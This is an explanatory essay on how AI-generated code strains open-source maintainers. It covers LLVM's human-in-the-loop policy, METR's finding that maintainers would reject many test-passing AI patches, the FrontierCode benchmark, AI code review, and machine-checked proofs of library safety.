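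- **Releases:** They choose what goes into each version, test it all together and repair older versions that people still use.
- **Security:** They investigate reported vulnerabilities and try to publish a fix before attackers can exploit them.
- **New chips:** They adapt the code to new hardware without slowing it down on the old.
- **Refusal:** They turn down changes that work but would cost too much to keep.

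PyTorch received 4,415 commits in the second quarter of 2026, or about 68 every working day, not counting changes that maintainers rejected. Reviewing a kernel can also require understanding the chip, the compiler and the serving engine that calls it, and few people know all three well.

### A kernel's first two years

Suppose a contributor has an AI agent write a faster attention kernel and offers it to a serving engine. This history is invented, but the problems in it resemble those of real systems:

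| Month | What happens | What a maintainer does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The pull request reports a 30% speedup for the kernel | Asks for timings in a whole model, where the kernel turns out to crash under `torch.compile` |
| 2 | The contributor fixes the crash | Accepts the kernel for the input sizes where it is faster and keeps the old one for the rest |
| 5 | A user gets wrong answers at an unusual batch size | Reproduces the fault, switches the kernel off for that size and adds a test |
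| 9 | A new compiler version rounds one step differently, and a test fails | Decides whether the kernel is wrong or the test is too strict |
| 14 | A new chip comes out, and the kernel runs slowly on it | Chooses between a second version and the chip vendor's own kernel |
| 20 | The engine changes how it stores the KV cache, and the contributor no longer replies | Rewrites the kernel or deletes it |

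The 30% figure in the pull request doesn't measure anything in the last four rows. An agent could probably do much of the technical work in those rows, such as reproducing the fault or rewriting the kernel for the new cache, but someone would still have to decide whether a kernel that now helps fewer users is worth another rewrite.

More testing at the start would catch some of these problems, but a kernel can run in far more situations than anyone tests. For the FastKernels benchmark, Oliaro and colleagues recorded 12.4 million operator calls from 11 running models. Merging identical calls left about 87,700 distinct cases. Their isolated test used 582 of these, or less than 1%.

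### More changes than people can review

LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* reports that during 2025 the project's developers noticed a growing number of "nuisance contributions" that people had produced with language models, but it doesn't give a count. The project had always received some poor contributions and had managed without a formal rule against them.

A fall in the quality of submitted changes can overload reviewers even if each review takes no longer than before. If a review takes one hour, maintainers spend about 1.7 hours reviewing per accepted change when six in ten changes are worth accepting, and 10 hours when only one in ten is.

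LLVM calls a contribution "extractive" if reviewing and merging it takes more work than the contribution is worth to the project. Its maintainers used to review almost anything, because someone who put effort into writing a change might become a long-term contributor. An AI-generated change takes so little effort that it is much weaker evidence of the submitter's interest in the project.

Bug reports cause the same problem. LLVM's policy drew on a post by Seth Larson about "slop" security reports sent to Python projects. Accurate reports make work too. A maintainer can close a false report once someone has shown it is false, but a true one still needs a fix, a test and a release. Anthropic says that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its program for securing widely used software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. The hard part was then patching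 them fast enough.

Maintainers gain more when they choose the task themselves. OpenAI's developers, for example, used Codex to remove unpredictable optimization rules from Triton. Outsiders can also help if they check the results before sending them. When the coding company Cognition used AI agents to audit the tasks in one of its benchmarks, an agent found a security vulnerability in a real project. People confirmed it before telling the maintainers.

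In a METR study in early 2025, AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers. The models have improved a lot since then, so the result may no longer hold, but LLVM lists the study among the influences on its AI tool policy.

### LLVM's "human in the loop" rule

LLVM lets contributors use any tool, but they must read and review everything a language model produces before asking anyone else to look at it. The contributor counts as the author, is fully accountable for the change and should be able to answer questions about it. The rule covers design proposals, bug reports and review comments as well as code.

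| Use of AI | LLVM's rule |
|---|---|
| Generated code that the contributor has reviewed and can explain | Allowed, with a label if there is a substantial amount |
| Generated documentation that a person has corrected | Allowed |
| A review tool that people opt into and supervise | Allowed |
| A review tool that posts comments no person has checked | Banned |
| An agent that acts in the project's online spaces without human approval | Banned |
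| Fixing an issue labeled "good first issue" | Banned |
| The Bazel-fixer bot | Allowed, as the only exception |

The Bazel-fixer bot maintains files that tell the build tool Bazel how the parts of LLVM depend on one another. It combines language models with dwyu, an ordinary program that checks these dependencies. The job suits a bot because it is narrow and repetitive, and because a missing dependency usually stops the software from building, so someone soon notices.

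A maintainer who thinks a change breaks the rule can post a standard reply asking the contributor to justify it. If the contributor doesn't improve the change, moderators can lock the discussion.

One objection is that the rule depends on who has read the code, not on how good it is, so it would exclude a perfect fix from an unsupervised agent and allow a bad one from a careless person. LLVM's answer is essentially that reviewers can't tell good changes from bad ones without spending time on them, and the project is short of reviewer time. Requiring contributors to read the code first moves some of that work back to the person who wants the change accepted.

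LLVM's policy is hard to enforce because a maintainer cannot see whether a contributor has read the code. The maintainer can only ask questions, which the contributor may pass on to a model. The LLVM Project Council found broad support for the policy when accepting it, but expects to refine it with experience.

### Passing tests and getting merged

LLVM would have less need for such a rule if nearly all AI-written changes were good enough to accept. METR tested whether they are, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model fixes a reported fault and automatic tests check the result. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted.

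The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, even though that code had been accepted the first time, so their verdicts were strict or inconsistent. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. Some of the rejected changes were poorly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't fix the fault.

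The study covered scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which are Python tools for machine learning, documentation and testing. The human-written fixes changed about 17 lines on average, so the review work was very different from reviewing a 7,000-line GPU kernel. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, now more than a year old. The models could not respond to the reviews, as a human contributor would, so the study doesn't show that they were unable to write acceptable code.

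### FrontierCode

Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark tries to turn a maintainer's judgment into a test that a computer can run many times. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing the request and the conditions for accepting a solution. The conditions go well beyond correct output:

| Question | How the benchmark checks |
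|---|---|
| Does the change work? | It runs hidden tests. On open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts them to details such as the function names in the solution |
| Are the agent's own tests any good? | It runs them on the original code, where they have to fail |
| Does the change stay within its purpose? | It limits which files and how many lines the agent may change |
| Does it break or clutter the project? | It runs the project's build, existing tests and style checks |
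| Is it well designed? | A language model grades it against the maintainer's written criteria |

In one task, the agent had to send every warning in a C++ program through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a reason to reject the change.

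A solution that fails any such "blocking" condition scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of conditions it meets. Suppose one of a model's four attempts fails a blocking condition and the others score 1, 0.8 and 0.6. The model's overall score is the average, 60%, although 75% of its attempts passed.

Version 2.0 came out in October 2026. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), it has 43% more blocking conditions than version 1.1, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines. Many of the conditions test thoroughness. For example, if a request mentions a bug and the same bug exists in similar code nearby, the agent should fix both.

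| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

The harder version showed differences between models that had looked similar. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2. No attempt can score above 100%, so at least 49.1% of its attempts must have met every blocking condition, and the true share is probably higher.

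The benchmark may also be stricter than real projects. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted. In its audits, Cognition often found unusual cases that the accepted code handled badly, so some merged code would presumably fail the benchmark too.

It is unclear how well the scores predict performance on kernels and compilers. Version 2.0 includes performance optimizations and security patches, and the warning task was in C++, which much low-level software uses. But the maintainers Lu and colleagues quote work on higher-level projects, such as Celery (background tasks), Budibase (business apps), uppy (file uploads) and Mattermost (team chat). Cognition planned to keep the tasks private so that models could not train on them, which also prevents outsiders from counting how many are low-level.

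FrontierCode also leaves out much of the work that maintainers do after a change is written. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent gets a single issue and works on it alone in an isolated environment. It doesn't have to answer a reviewer's questions or repair the change when a new chip comes out a year later.

### AI as a reviewer

If people can't review changes as fast as AI writes them, AI could do some of the reviewing. Anthropic's automated reviewer, for example, would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

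Catching a third of the bugs may not keep up with the growth in code. With eight times as much code per engineer as in 2024 and the same rate of incidents per line, more than five times as many bugs as before would remain (8 × 2/3 ≈ 5.3).

The rate per line may have changed. Anthropic says many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026.

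Reviewing also involves more than finding bugs. In the invented history above, an AI reviewer might have spotted the crash in month 0 or the wrong answers in month 5. Deciding whether the project should take on another attention kernel would require knowing what the users need and how much work the maintainers can absorb. A company can set such priorities for its own reviewer, but the maintainers of an open-source project often work for different companies and may not agree on them.

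### Proofs for 123 libraries

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, proposes avoiding much of this review by having an AI prove that its code is correct instead of having people read it. He argues that a model's tendency to make things up does little harm here, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program, so people can verify it thoroughly once and then rely on it.

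LLVM's policy already lists a change that comes with a proof from Alive2 as one example of a good contribution, and calls this "a strong signal of value and correctness". Alive2 checks whether compiler optimizations preserve a program's meaning.

Proofs used to take too much work for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) puts the work of verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, at 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

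They started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs and watch for crashes. Turning one of these tests into a proof took three steps:

1. Software converted the test into a mathematical statement that the compiled program would finish normally on every input below a certain size.
2. Claude wrote a proof of the statement for the proof assistant Rocq. If a bug made the statement false, Claude first repaired the library.
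3. Rocq checked the proof.

A fuzz test might try a billion files and still miss the one that crashes the program, while the proof covers every file within the limit. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

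The proofs total about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 instructions needs around 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, because Rocq checks them, but people still have to review the statements being proved, as with CompCert.

The statements about the libraries are useful but narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits, which leave a good deal unproved:

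- **Correct results:** A library that returned an empty file for every input would never crash, so it could have a valid proof.
- **Other uses of the library:** The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests call the libraries. An app may call other functions, or the same ones in a different order.
- **Larger inputs and other machines:** The inputs are under 64 MB, and the programs run in a single thread on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. Most servers use other kinds of processor.
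- **The next version:** A proof applies to one compiled program. When maintainers change the library, someone has to prove the new version.

Claude can also prove that code gives correct results if it has a precise description of what those results should be. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that Linux's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. Triage, releases and many design decisions can't be proved correct this way because they have no such standard.

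GPU kernels are harder to verify, and a proof that one won't crash would also be less useful, because a kernel that wrongly fills its output with zeros can still be memory-safe.

The most promising use may be keeping old code working. If AI can update a proof automatically after each change, maintainers could accept routine repairs with much less reading. They would have to decide once what to prove, and revisit that decision only when the library's purpose changes. Anthropic's results make this more plausible, but the proofs cover particular versions, and it is still unknown how much work it would take to keep them current over years of changes.

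### Who stays responsible

Someone who takes responsibility for a kernel has to be reachable when it fails, understand why it works as it does, and have the authority to repair or remove it. They also have to stay in the role or find a successor.

AI can already help maintainers understand a project's code. An agent that reads the project's whole history could know more about a five-year-old kernel than a new maintainer does. The difference in how long human and AI maintainers stay with a project is also smaller than it seems, because companies retire their models but people change jobs too. When either is replaced, a new model can read the same records as a new person.

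Authority and accountability are harder to transfer to an agent. Under LLVM's policy, the contributor must ensure that the project has the legal right to use the code, including any copyrighted material a model may have reproduced. If an agent merges a change that breaks thousands of users' systems, those users need someone who can stop the agent, reverse the change and explain what will happen next. A project could give an agent the technical power to do this, but it would still need a person or organization to answer for the agent's decisions.

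AI alone does not maintain PyTorch, vLLM, Triton, LLVM or Linux. The Bazel-fixer bot does ongoing maintenance in LLVM, but only on a small set of files and with the Project Council's permission. The experiments with VibeTensor and Anthropic's C compiler gave agents more freedom, but neither tested whether agents could support users through years of releases.

LLVM bans the use of AI to fix "good first issues" because some of the newcomers who work on them become maintainers. These issues are usually not urgent, and an agent could probably fix many of them in minutes. Under the ban, simple faults stay open longer, and some of the people it trains may never be needed if AI becomes good enough to run the project. But if AI does the easy work and still can't take responsibility for the rest, the project will have fewer people who can.
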